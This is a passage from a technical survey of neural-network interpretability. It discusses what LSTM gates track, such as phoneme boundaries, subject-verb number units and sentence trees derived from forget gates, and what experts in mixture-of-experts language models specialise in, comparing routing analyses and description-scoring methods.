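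The network in the moneybag game had this design, so it does not by itself solve the problem of gates that carry information. Arras and colleagues also describe a version with no gates, in which credit passes back evenly to every step. Both versions lack the forget gate, whose removal did the most damage in Greff and colleagues' experiments. Arras and colleagues acknowledge that their simplified LSTMs may need more memory cells to solve the same problems.

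## What have LSTM gates been found to track?

Researchers have found that some forget gates in trained recurrent networks stay open almost permanently, and that the values of some gates jump at the boundaries between speech sounds. They have also found two memory entries whose gates preserve the grammatical number of a subject until its verb appears. Other researchers derived whole sentence structures from forget gates, but much of the apparent accuracy of those structures came from the method used to build them.

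### Gates that stay open

In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015), Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* or of the Linux source code. They classed a gate as left-saturated when its value was below 0.1 and right-saturated when above 0.9. They then ran the networks on new text and recorded the fraction of time each gate spent in each state.

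Several forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time. When a forget gate is 1, the memory update becomes $c_t = c_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde{c}_t$, so the memory entry acts as an integrator, adding up everything the network writes to it. No forget gate stayed near 0, which would have left its entry with no memory of earlier characters. No output gate was always open or always shut.

Karpathy and colleagues found that, in all their models, gates in the second and third layers were often close to fully open or fully shut, while those in the first layer mostly took intermediate values. They could not explain this difference. Describing gates as switches fits the upper layers of these networks much better than the first.

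The threshold of 0.9 is also too low to identify long memory, because the losses compound at each step. One entry in the same study tracked whether the text was inside quotation marks, in one case for about 230 characters. A forget gate would have to stay at about 0.997 to keep even half of a value for that long if the value were not refreshed.

Karpathy and colleagues found the quotation entry by colouring the text according to the memory value $\tanh(c)$, not by looking at gates. The same method revealed an entry that counted down the length of each line. The colours don't show how the gates produce these patterns. For the quotation entry, the input gate might open only at a quotation mark, or it might stay open while the candidate is large only at a quotation mark.

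*The RNN Homunculus* (2026) gives a similar warning about forget gates. An LSTM that had learned a memory task had higher forget-gate values on tokens with no useful information, as expected if it was protecting its memory from them. But the input gate and candidate can still change the memory at those tokens, so the average forget-gate value does not show whether the memory survived. The study therefore also measured how much the hidden state changed.

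### Boundaries between speech sounds

Gates in speech networks track the boundaries between phonemes, the sounds that make up words. Wang, Chung and Lee (2017), in *Gate Activation Signal Analysis for Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained small recurrent networks to reproduce recorded speech, without labels showing where phonemes began. For each short frame of sound, they averaged a gate's values over all 32 memory entries, and marked a boundary wherever this average rose most sharply. They counted a boundary as correct if it was within 20 milliseconds of a real one.

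Marking a boundary every 40 milliseconds finds 99.99% of the real boundaries and gets an F1 score of 71, even though nearly half of the marks are wrong. Wang and colleagues therefore used the R-value, which penalizes extra boundaries and gives the same method only 30.5 out of 100.

On this measure, the LSTM's forget gate scored 79.2, its input gate 70.8 and its output gate 62.0. The output gate did no better than marking a boundary every 80 milliseconds, which scored 62.2. The best result, 82.5, came from the update gate of a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM in which one gate controls both keeping and overwriting. All these figures slightly overstate performance, because Wang and colleagues tried different thresholds and reported the best results.

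The forget gate clearly carries information about phoneme boundaries, but it may be reacting to any abrupt change in the sound. Speech tends to change abruptly where one phoneme ends and another starts, so a gate that did this would also score well. A conventional clustering method, which groups similar stretches of sound, scored 81.6 on the same recordings, higher than any LSTM gate. Wang and colleagues did not alter the gates, so their results don't show whether the network needs these jumps in gate activity to reproduce the sound.

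Wu and King had already seen forget-gate peaks at phoneme boundaries in a network that generates speech. They did not find this surprising, because that network's input explicitly marks the boundaries. Wang and colleagues' evidence is stronger because their networks received only sound.

### Two units for singular and plural

An English verb agrees with its subject even when a noun of a different number comes between them, as in "the boy near the cars greets". A network that predicts one word at a time has to retain the fact that "boy" is singular while it processes "cars". In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) looked for where an LSTM stores this information.

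Lakretz and colleagues studied a language model that Kristina Gulordava and colleagues had trained on Wikipedia, but not specifically on agreement. It has two layers of 650 units, where each unit consists of one memory entry, its gates and its output. They switched off the 1,300 units one at a time by fixing each unit's output at zero. After each ablation, they gave the network the beginnings of hundreds of sentences and checked how often it assigned a higher probability to the correct verb form than to the wrong one, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

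Two units in the second layer stood out. Removing unit 988 hurt performance only when the subject was singular, and removing unit 776 hurt it only when the subject was plural. In the table, "little change" means a drop of less than 10%.

| Example sentence | Full network | Without unit 988 (singular) | Without unit 776 (plural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy greets | 100% | little change | little change |
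| the boy near the car greets | 99.2% | little change | little change |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | 54.2% | little change |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0% | little change | 48.0% |
| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | little change | 78.3% |
| the boy openly and deliberately greets | 98.7% | 82.0% | little change |
| the boys openly and deliberately greet | 99.3% | little change | 79.2% |

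Removing any other single unit did not consistently reduce accuracy on the harder cases to chance. On natural sentences from an earlier agreement test, removing the plural unit lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing the singular unit had no comparable effect. That test mixed many kinds of sentence, and the singular unit's role showed only in sentences built to isolate it.

Lakretz and colleagues then used the LSTM's equations to work out what the gates would have to do to store grammatical number reliably, and compared this with the recorded gate values. The ideal values for the singular unit are as follows, with a dash where the account makes no prediction.

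| Word just read | Forget gate | Input gate | Output gate | What happens in the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | – | – | – | – |
| boy | 0 | 1 | – | Old content disappears and "singular" goes in |
| near | 1 | 0 | – | "Singular" stays |
| the | 1 | 0 | – | "Singular" stays |
| cars | 1 | 0 | 1 | "Singular" stays, "plural" cannot enter, and the unit passes its content on for the next prediction |
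| greets | – | – | – | The unit no longer needs to hold the number |

The output gate has to open at "cars" because the network predicts each word after reading the one before it. If the sentence begins with "the boys" instead, the singular unit's input gate should stay shut at the subject, and the plural unit's should open.

The recorded gates of both units matched this pattern, except that the input gate was low but not fully closed at the word right after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this delay in closing helps with compound nouns, where the second noun determines the number.

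The stored value suggests that this small opening may matter. Both units store their number as a negative memory value, and the singular unit's value is below −1 by the time the network has to predict the verb. A single write to an empty memory cannot take the value below −1, because the input gate is at most 1 and the candidate is at least −1. So either some old content remained in memory at "boy", or later words lowered the value further, which the partly open gate at "near" would allow.

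The negative value is then multiplied by negative output weights to singular verb forms. The product is positive, so "greets" becomes more likely and "greet" less likely. The account therefore covers how grammatical number enters the unit, stays there and affects the prediction.

### What the number units' gates do not reveal

Removing either unit made little difference to "the boy greets", so the network must also store number somewhere else. To find out where, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the subject's number from all the other units as the network read the subject. They then tested the same probe at later words in sentences where the two nouns differed in number, scoring it from 0 (consistently wrong) through 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect).

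The probe did well for the first few words, but its score fell to 0 around the second noun. At "cars", it reliably gave the wrong answer because these units had switched to the number of the latest noun. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten such short-range units in the second layer. Removing all ten reduced accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than removing random sets of ten units did.

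Someone who watched only the gates of units 776 and 988 would miss this second system, which may explain some of the network's errors. The full network chose the wrong verb in 12.8% of sentences like "the boy near the cars greets". Lakretz and colleagues noticed that the two long-range units almost always held the correct number even when the network made this error, and suspected that the short-range units had interfered. The gates in the table can therefore work correctly while the network gets the verb wrong, so they don't fully explain its output.

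The number units' gates also need a signal that the verb is still to come. To look for one, Lakretz and colleagues trained another linear model to predict how many phrases were still open at each word. The model explained about 85% of the variation and gave especially large weights to a small group of units. On most of the tests with a noun between subject and verb, removing this group reduced agreement accuracy more than removing random sets of the same size.

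Within this group, the activity of unit 1150 rose from the subject onwards and dropped right after the verb, even when another clause with its own verb came in between. The unit had strongly positive connections to the forget gates of both number units and strongly negative connections to their input gates. While active, it therefore pushes the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, which is the pattern in the table between "boy" and "greets".

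The evidence for this control is less direct than the evidence for the number units because it comes from the size of the connections. Removing unit 1150 alone did not consistently reduce accuracy on the harder cases to chance, and the drop in accuracy that Lakretz and colleagues report for the syntax units came from removing them as a group. Even the ablations of units 776 and 988 removed each unit's entire output rather than altering individual gates. A more direct test would hold the singular unit's input gate open at "cars" and check whether the plural noun overwrites the stored value.

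The term "long-range" also needs some care, because earlier text affected the two number units only briefly in one test. Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, measured how long each unit of the same network stays affected by earlier text. They took 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina*, replaced the first part of each with random passages, and counted how many words into the unchanged second part the difference in a unit's activity had halved. This took only about 3 words for the two number units and about 7 for unit 1150.

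This is compatible with what Lakretz and colleagues found. In Chien and colleagues' sentences, a comma and "and" joined the two parts, so the second part would often bring a new subject, and a number unit should then drop the old number. How long a unit keeps information depends on the sentence, which an average over many sentences hides. Chien and colleagues also found that most units showed little trace of the first part when it ended with a full stop. This fits the idea that the network clears much of its memory between sentences, although they measured the units' activity and not their gates.

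### A failure that the gates predicted

*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) repeated the search in 20 Italian models that differed only in their random starting points. In 19 of them, the most important number unit had the same gate pattern as in the original network, with the input gate opening at the subject and then closing, and the forget gate staying high until the verb. The units stored number in different ways. In seven networks, a single unit used positive values for one number and negative values for the other, while other networks had units for only one number.

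In Italian, as in English, the networks relied on very few units. For plural subjects followed by a singular noun, removing the two most important units lowered average accuracy to chance. Removing more of the important units lowered it to about 10%, because the networks then chose the singular verb almost every time. Other units were similarly specialized for grammatical gender, which Italian adjectives have to match.

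The gate pattern also leads to a prediction about sentences with one subject-verb pair nested inside another, such as "the boy that the girls near the car watch greets". The number unit stores "singular" at "boy" and has to keep its input gate shut until "greets", so it can't also store "plural" for "girls". The short-range units could briefly store that "plural", but they switch to singular at "car". The network should therefore get "greets" right and "watch" wrong.

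As predicted, when the two subjects differed in number, the Italian network did much better than chance on the outer verb and worse than chance on the inner one. When the inner verb directly followed its subject, as in "the boy that the girls watch greets", accuracy on the inner verb was above chance again, presumably because of the short-range units. Italian speakers who took a similar test also made more mistakes on inner verbs, but they stayed above chance.

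This is unusually strong support for an interpretation of gates. The researchers used the interpretation to predict an error in a kind of sentence they had not used to identify the units, and the prediction could easily have failed.

### Sentence trees from forget gates

A more ambitious claim was that forget gates could reveal the entire structure of a sentence. Linguists represent this structure as a tree, where words form small phrases and small phrases form larger ones. *Ordered Neurons* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2018) introduced an LSTM whose memory was designed to follow such a tree. Its memory entries have a fixed order, with higher-ranking ones intended for information about long phrases and lower-ranking ones for short phrases.

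An extra "master" forget gate enforces the order. The network computes a softmax over the positions in the order and then takes a running total. If the softmax gives (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1), the running total is (0.1, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0), and these are the gate values. Because they can only rise along the order, the master gate always erases lower-ranking entries at least as much as higher-ranking ones. The amount forgotten at word $t$ is

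$$d_t = D - \sum_{k=1}^{D} \tilde{f}_{t,k},$$

where $D$ is the number of gate values and $\tilde{f}_{t,k}$ is the $k$-th of them. In the example this is 4 − 2.8 = 1.2.

The idea is that a network can discard more when a large phrase ends than when a small one does, so a high $d_t$ should mark a major boundary just before word $t$. Shen and colleagues trained the network only to predict words, computed $d_t$ for each word of a new sentence, and used an algorithm to turn these scores into a tree.

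They compared the trees with those that linguists had drawn for the Penn Treebank, using the F1 score, which measures how many phrases two trees share on a scale from 0 to 100. Trees built from the second of the network's three layers averaged 47.7, against 18.4 for random trees. Those from the first layer averaged only 20.0, and those from the third 36.6. The second layer's result was the best at the time for a network trained without any trees.

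Dyer, Melis and Blunsom (2019), in *A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing*, then tried the same thing with an ordinary LSTM. It had no ordered memory or master gate, so they summed its forget gates at each word to measure how much it was forgetting. This scored 47.0 with the same tree-building algorithm. The ordered network's special gates made almost no difference on the standard test set, though it kept a clearer lead on sentences of up to ten words (65.1 to 60.1).

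One explanation could be that all LSTMs learn sentence structure and show it in their forget gates. Dyer and colleagues found that the algorithm itself accounted for part of the score.

### A tree builder that favours English

The algorithm works from the top down. It finds the word with the highest score and splits the sentence just before it, then does the same within each part until only single words remain. Consider "young children sing songs loudly", with these invented scores for how much the network forgets at each word:

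| young | children | sing | songs | loudly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

1. "Sing" has the highest score, so the first split gives "young children" and "sing songs loudly".
2. "Young children" has only two words, so it can split in only one way.
3. "Sing" still has the highest score in "sing songs loudly", so it splits off alone and leaves "songs loudly".

The result is ((young children) (sing (songs loudly))). The algorithm used only the highest of the five scores, the one for "sing". The other four could have taken any lower values without changing the tree.

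A more natural analysis would first join "sing" and "songs" and then add "loudly": ((young children) ((sing songs) loudly)). The algorithm can't produce this tree from any set of scores. It separates "children" from "sing" in the first step only if "sing" has the highest score, and that same score then makes it separate "sing" from "songs". The wrong tree still gets partial credit because it has two of the three correct phrases below the level of the whole sentence.

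Dyer and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If $a_n$ is the number of trees that the algorithm can produce for $n$ words, then $a_1 = a_2 = 1$ and, for longer sentences,

$$a_n = 2a_{n-1} + \sum_{k=3}^{n-1} a_{k-1}\,a_{n-k}.$$

The first term covers sentences whose highest-scoring word comes first or last, and the sum covers those where it is the $k$-th word, with $k-1$ words before it and $n-k$ after it. (The formula printed in the paper starts the sum at $k = 2$, which counts some trees twice.) The algorithm can produce 13 of the 14 possible trees for five words and 2,327 of 4,862 for ten, and the share falls towards zero as sentences get longer.

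Among the trees that remain, the algorithm favors right-branching ones. With three words, it groups the last two together, which makes the tree right-branching, if the first or second word has the highest score. It groups the first two together only if the third word does. Random scores therefore give a right-branching tree two times out of three. English sentences are mostly right-branching too. A program that ignores the words and always attaches each word to everything after it scores 39.8 on the Penn Treebank test set. The ordered network's 47.7 is only about 8 points better than this fixed rule.

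To test the effect of direction, Dyer and colleagues changed the algorithm to split just after the highest-scoring word, which reverses the bias. The ordinary LSTM's score fell from 47.0 to 33.8. This drop probably overstates the effect of the bias, because the change also moves each boundary to the other side of the word where the forgetting took place. When they sampled trees at random from each version, the original scored only about 3 points more than the reversed version.

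Du, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Exploiting Syntactic Structure for Better Language Modeling*, provide a cleaner comparison. They assigned each score to the gap between two words, so once the algorithm has split at a gap, that gap's score cannot force a second split. Their ordered network scored 44.2 with the biased algorithm and 39.0 with this unbiased one.

| Source of the trees | F1 on the standard test set |
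|---|---|
| Random trees | 18.4 |
| Always right-branching | 39.8 |
| Ordered LSTM, biased algorithm (Shen and colleagues) | 47.7 |
| Ordinary LSTM, biased algorithm (Dyer and colleagues) | 47.0 |
| Ordinary LSTM, bias reversed (Dyer and colleagues) | 33.8 |
| Ordered LSTM, biased algorithm (Du and colleagues) | 44.2 |
| Ordered LSTM, unbiased algorithm (Du and colleagues) | 39.0 |

Without help from the algorithm, the ordered network's gates did no better than the fixed rule. But even with no built-in preference for right-branching, they did far better than random trees, so they carry some information about sentence structure.

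Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Branching Bias of Syntax Extracted from Pre-trained Language Models*, developed a general test for this kind of bias. They reversed the word order of every sentence, which turns a right-branching language into a left-branching one, and compared a method's results on the original and reversed versions. An unbiased method should do about equally well on both. When they gave the algorithm of Shen and colleagues random scores, it did 3.2 points better on normal English than on reversed English. This gap must come from the algorithm, since random scores contain no information about the sentences.

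Li and colleagues also built trees from an LSTM's hidden states, using a method that had passed this test. These trees scored 28.7, against 18.3 for trees built from random hidden states. Ordinary LSTMs therefore seem to learn something about phrases, but this result concerns their hidden states, not their gates.

### What the forget gates were tracking instead

If the ordered network's gates don't follow the linguists' trees closely, they might follow something else. In *Latent Tree Learning with Ordered Neurons*, Zhang (2020) retrained the network from five random starting points and compared the resulting trees. The trees agreed with each other at an F1 of 65.7, compared with 24.8 for random trees, but agreed with the linguists' trees at only 46.4. So the five networks had learned much the same pattern, which differed consistently from the linguists'.

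One large difference was where the networks divided subordinate clauses. In a sample of 30, the five networks put the most important boundary directly before the main or auxiliary verb in 67% to 90% of cases. The linguists' trees never put it there. For example, one network separated "before prices" from "stabilize" in "before prices stabilize", though the whole clause should have stayed together.

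Zhang suggests this happens because the network predicts words from left to right. When it reaches "before", the words so far don't show whether a clause will follow or only a short phrase such as "before noon". A verb is a much clearer sign that a large new phrase has begun. On this explanation, the forget gates reflect what helps predict the next word, which overlaps only partly with grammar.

Du and colleagues have evidence that supports the same conclusion. They trained a version of the ordered network in which the master forget gates had to match the linguists' trees as well as help predict words. The gates' trees became much closer to the linguists', with F1 rising from 39.0 to 54.4 under the unbiased algorithm, but the network predicted words no better, with perplexity unchanged at 55.9.

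### Why the number units are the stronger case

The work on number units and on trees both started from a sensible idea about what gates should do. The number account specified values for particular gates at particular words, so the recordings could have contradicted it at any of those words. The tree account predicted only that the network would forget more at larger boundaries, and researchers judged it by a single score for the finished trees. A tree builder that supplied much of the structure itself could raise that score even if the gates didn't behave as predicted.

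The two cases also differ in whether the researchers intervened on the network. Removing units 776 and 988 damaged agreement in the sentences where this was expected and had almost no effect on easy sentences. Shen and colleagues only observed their gates, so even a perfect match with the linguists' trees would not have shown that the network's predictions depend on the gates.

Zhang's result suggests a narrower claim, that the ordered network discards information about earlier words when it reaches a verb. Researchers could test this in the same way as the number units, by holding the master forget gate at a typical value at each verb and measuring which later predictions change. If the claim is right, predictions after verbs should get worse, and holding the gate at other words should do less harm.

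## What do the experts in a mixture-of-experts model specialise in?

Experts process some kinds of tokens more than others, but few specialise in a subject such as biology or law. Researchers have variously concluded that experts specialise in whole subjects, particular words or parts of speech, word meanings, narrow tasks such as closing a bracket, and bundles of unrelated features. How much a routing choice can explain depends on which of these is right. If an expert handled only legal text, routing a token to it would show that the model had treated the token as legal, but the choice would show much less if the expert also handled recipes and circuit diagrams.

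### Subjects or words

The first two answers date from 2024 or earlier and rest on models that newer ones have overtaken. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) names the technical reports on OLMoE and several DeepSeek models as sources of the view that experts cover broad subjects. OLMoE is a small open model with 64 experts in each layer, 8 of which process each token. A survey, *Mixture-of-Experts in Remote Sensing* (2026), says the OLMoE developers' analysis showed strong specialisation, with some experts focused on particular parts of the training data.

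Other developers looked for experts that specialised in particular subjects and did not find them. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), who built the OpenMoE models, compared routing across general text, programming languages, natural languages and everyday tasks. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2025) reports that the OpenMoE team saw no coherent pattern at that level, only experts that favoured certain tokens, such as special characters or auxiliary verbs. The developers of Mixtral, which has eight experts per layer, were surprised to find no obvious link between topic and expert. They concluded that routing followed syntax more closely.

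Lasy and colleagues repeated the Mixtral test on gpt-oss-20b, a later OpenAI model with 32 experts per layer. They took about 10 million tokens from 16 sources, including scientific papers, legal documents and code. For each expert and source, they divided the source's share of the expert's tokens by its share of all tokens. If 5% of all tokens come from legal documents but 20% of an expert's do, the ratio is 4. Most ratios were close to 1, whereas true subject experts would have very high ratios for one source and ratios near 0 for the rest. A few experts did have high ratios for a source such as GitHub, so someone looking for striking examples would find some.

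The main evidence on parts of speech comes from *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models* (Antoine, Béchet and Langlais, 2024), which ran 5,000 English sentences through six models. In Phi-3.5-MoE, which selects 2 of 16 experts, the two busiest experts for a part of speech handled 48% of its tokens on average, compared with 12.5% if the router had spread them evenly. For punctuation, the figure reached 84.5% in one layer. An even spread is a lenient comparison, though, because an expert that receives many tokens of every kind would exceed it without being specialised.

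Antoine and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict a token's part of speech from only the experts selected for it in each layer. Its accuracy ranged from 0.75 for OLMoE to 0.89 for Phi-3.5-MoE. Always guessing a word's most common part of speech scored 0.91. So the routers may have sorted tokens by grammar, but sorting them by individual word would also have been enough to produce this result.

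How much the current token alone determines routing depends on the model. Lasy and colleagues used only the current token to predict which experts the router would select. The F1 score was 0.56 in a middle layer of OLMoE but only 0.30 in a middle layer of the newer gpt-oss-20b. Predictors that used information from the hidden state scored about 0.74 for OLMoE and 0.73 for gpt-oss-20b. Lists of the tokens most often routed to each expert therefore capture a fair part of OLMoE's routing but much less of gpt-oss-20b's.

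### The same word with different meanings

If routing depended only on the word, a word would go to the same experts in any sentence. Olson and colleagues tested this in six models, the largest of which was DeepSeek-R1. They collected 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word. In some pairs the word's meaning changes, as with "carry" in "you must carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water". In a second test, they replaced one word in a sentence with a close or a more distant alternative, such as changing "glorious" in "My last show was glorious!" to "splendid" or to "notable".

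For each pair they counted the experts that both versions used and corrected for chance. If a router selects $k$ of $N$ experts, two random selections share $k^2/N$ experts on average, so the corrected overlap for $o$ shared experts is

$$\frac{o - k^2/N}{k - k^2/N}.$$

DeepSeek-R1 selects 8 of 256 experts, so two random selections would share 0.25 experts on average. If two sentences share six experts, their overlap corrected for chance is (6 − 0.25)/(8 − 0.25) ≈ 0.74.

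In all six models and both tests, overlap was higher when the meaning stayed the same. The differences were statistically reliable but small, averaging no more than a few hundredths across layers. In DeepSeek-R1, a difference of 0.06 would be about half an expert out of eight. Meaning therefore affects only a minority of the selections. The effect was largest in the middle layers.

The tests may also exaggerate the effect somewhat. Olson and colleagues asked each model to define the word and recorded the routing at that point, which makes the model more likely than usual to represent the word's meaning. In the first test, sentences that use a word in the same sense are also more likely to share a topic. The substitution test avoids that problem because the rest of the sentence doesn't change.

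### Narrow tasks

Herbst and colleagues argue that subjects and words are both the wrong categories for describing what experts specialise in. An expert might be active only in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics, but specialise in closing brackets there rather than in LaTeX in general.

Neurons in ordinary language models are often polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to label. Herbst and colleagues tested whether a single neuron could identify each of 58 concepts in 12 models. Neurons inside experts did better than those in ordinary models, especially where the router selected a small fraction of the experts. Part of this advantage may come from the search, because they used the best layer for each concept and, in MoE models, the best expert. OLMoE has 1,024 experts across its 16 layers, while an ordinary model has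 one sub-network per layer. They also probed each expert only on tokens that the router had already sent to it, which can make the remaining distinctions easier.

Clean neurons would not make a clean expert in any case. An expert with a thousand neurons could respond to a thousand unrelated concepts, each with its own neuron. Herbst and colleagues therefore labelled whole experts as well:

1. They looked for passages in which the expert wrote strongly to the hidden state. As a measure they used $g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x)\rVert$, the routing weight times the length of the expert's output vector, since an expert with a high weight can still output almost nothing.
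2. They gave a language model the 20 passages with the highest peaks, along with the words that the expert promoted most at those peaks, and asked for a one-sentence label.
3. They asked a language model to judge which of 20 further passages fitted the label. The expert had been active in 10 of these, and other experts from the same layer had been active in the other 10.

Most experts in the 14 labelled layers, which came from three models, had F1 scores above 0.8. In OLMoE, one expert in layer 14, the second-to-last, completed abbreviations from role-playing games, and another in layer 15 closed LaTeX brackets. An expert in an early layer completed chemical names such as "glutamine". An expert in a Qwen model responded to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran. One OLMoE expert had a label close to a subject, patents and legal documents.

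They supported the labels with a measure that needs no human categories. They grouped the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters of similar words and calculated how much the words each expert promotes differ from the layer's average. In OLMoE's late layers, this score was much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which they interpreted as a sign that the experts perform narrow tasks.

Finer clusters tend to raise the score anyway. Suppose half of a layer's words are about biology, and so are half of one expert's, but the expert's biology words are all about bees. With two categories, biology and everything else, the expert's mix of words matches the layer's, so it scores 0. Splitting biology into bees and the rest of biology makes the score positive, and splitting a category can never lower it. The comparatively low score with 10 clusters is therefore stronger evidence that experts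 don't specialise in broad subjects than the gap between the two scores is that they specialise in narrow tasks.

### Bundles of unrelated features

Text contains far more topics, constructions and formats than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle many of them. Lasy and colleagues ask whether the ones handled by the same expert are related. If so, an expert for medicine would handle anatomy, diseases and medical procedures. Under their alternative, superposed specialization, one expert handles several largely unrelated things.

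They give two reasons to expect this. First, closely related features often occur together and can interfere if one expert has to process them all, whereas features that rarely occur together, such as bruises and electrical resistors, can share an expert without interfering. Second, load balancing could have a similar effect. If a batch of training text covers only a few subjects, the router can use all the experts only by splitting each subject among them. This second reason is less convincing for OLMoE, whose batches of 4 million tokens can hold thousands of documents.

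To test the idea, they needed a list of fine-grained features, which they took from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs the hidden state from that list:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

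TopK keeps the largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training makes $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. Because only a few entries can be nonzero for each token, an entry often comes to represent one recognizable thing, such as the names of electronic components, and researchers then call it a feature. The autoencoders for OLMoE had 32,768 features, of which 32 were active at each token. Those for gpt-oss-20b had 131,072, with 64 or 128 active.

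Lasy and colleagues took the 20 features that best predicted each expert's selection, had a language model describe each feature, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If each expert covered a single subject, its 20 features should fall into one cluster. In the deepest layer tested in each model, they fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE.

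Random features would not fall into 20 different clusters, because some would coincide. The chance that 20 random features all miss a given cluster is $(49/50)^{20} \approx 0.67$, so they occupy about a third of the 50 clusters:

$$50\left(1 - (49/50)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

An expert's features are therefore more alike than random ones, but much more varied than they would be if the expert specialised in a single subject. The chance figure of 16.6 assumes clusters of equal size. With unequal clusters, random features would fall in the same cluster more often, so the true chance figure is probably lower and closer to 11.

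Predicting exactly one cluster per expert is also a strict version of the subject view, since a medical expert could easily occupy three or four of the 50 clusters that cover all of language. The count weights the twentieth feature as heavily as the first, so an expert with one main job and many minor ones can have the same count as an expert with eleven equal jobs.

Further evidence suggests that no single feature determines which experts are selected. When Lasy and colleagues predicted routing in a middle layer of gpt-oss-20b from only the most active feature at each token, the F1 score was 0.19, lower than the 0.30 from the token itself. The score rose to 0.63 with 32 features and 0.73 with 128.

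### How RouterInterp describes an expert

If an expert handles several unrelated things, a description based on its most typical passages will leave most of them out. Lasy and colleagues' method, RouterInterp, instead builds the description feature by feature.

1. **Find the features that lead to selection.** For each token, the method calculates an expert's margin, $m_i = s_i - \tau_i$. Here $s_i$ is the expert's router score and $\tau_i$ is the score it has to beat, which is the $k$-th highest among the other experts. With scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and two places available, the second expert has to beat 0 and has a margin of 1. The third has to beat 1 and has a margin of −1, so the router does not select it. The method then estimates how far the margin would fall without each active feature. It favours features that raise the margin mainly when the router selects the expert, assigns each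 feature to at most one expert, and keeps the top 45 per expert.
2. **Collect contrasting passages.** For each of these features, it gathers passages in which the feature is active and the router selects the expert, and others in which the feature is active but the router does not.
3. **Write the description.** A language model, here Claude Sonnet 5, reads the passages grouped by feature. It merges groups that show the same pattern and keeps distinct patterns separate.

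The result for one randomly chosen expert in gpt-oss-20b covers words for injuries such as "bruised" and "blister", code and scientific notation, the endings of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes. Someone who saw the expert selected on a single token would not guess this list.

To score a description, a second language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, reads it along with 100 new passages and predicts which ones the expert was active in. The expert was active in 15 of them, close to the share of tokens an average expert receives in these models. Two people who did the same task on 150 examples agreed with each other 81% of the time, and people agreed with the language model 86% of the time.

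| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "active" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Language model's summary of frequent token pairs | 0.42 | – |
| Language model's summary of whole passages | 0.42 | – |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

RouterInterp beats the token lists by a wide margin, but some of that margin comes from having a language model write the description. A language model also writes the summaries of token pairs and whole passages, and RouterInterp beats those by 0.07. This smaller difference is the better estimate of what the features add on gpt-oss-20b.

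Even the best descriptions there are rough. In one version of the test, the expert had been active in 47% of the passages the scorer picked, and the scorer found 64% of the passages in which the expert was active. That is much better than the 15% expected from random picks, but a reader who used the description to predict when the expert was active would still be wrong in about half of those predictions.

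### Why one method scores 0.8 in one study and 0.3 in another

Herbst and colleagues report scores above 0.8 for most experts, while Lasy and colleagues report 0.38 and 0.31 for the same method. Differences between the two tests explain most of the conflict.

The F1 score combines precision $P$, the share of "active" answers that are right, with recall $R$, the share of active passages that the scorer finds:

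$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

A scorer that ignores the description and always answers "active" finds every active passage, so its recall is $R = 1$. Its precision equals the share of active passages in the test. With 10 active and 10 inactive passages, as in the test by Herbst and colleagues, it scores $2 \times 0.5 / 1.5 \approx 0.67$. With 15 active passages out of 100, it scores $2 \times 0.15 / 1.15 \approx 0.26$. A score of 0.8 on the first test is only 0.13 higher than the score of this scorer, which doesn't use the description.

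The balance of the test also affects the scores of useful descriptions. Suppose a description lets the scorer recognize 80% of active passages and reject 80% of inactive ones. On the balanced test, its F1 is 0.80. On the test with 15 active and 85 inactive passages, the scorer correctly picks 12 active passages but also picks 17 inactive ones, so F1 falls to 0.55 although the description is just as good.

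Two other differences could account for the rest of the drop. Herbst and colleagues tested their labels on passages in which the expert was especially active, the same kind they wrote the labels from. Lasy and colleagues used passages containing any token the router had sent to the expert. Their scorer also rejected matches that depended only on a shared word, while the earlier scorer accepted a rough fit. In OLMoE, 19% of the labels from the earlier method were so narrow that they scored exactly 0.

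A label such as "closes LaTeX brackets" may therefore be correct for the tokens where an expert contributes most, but it doesn't describe what the expert does on most of the tokens it receives.

### Experts that serve every subject

Some experts seem to serve every subject. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. They grouped its 57 subjects into nine areas and, in each layer, ranked the experts by average routing weight in each area. From the experts that ranked in the top $k$ in more than 80% of the areas, they kept those with the best combination of high and steady ranks. They call such a group a standing committee.

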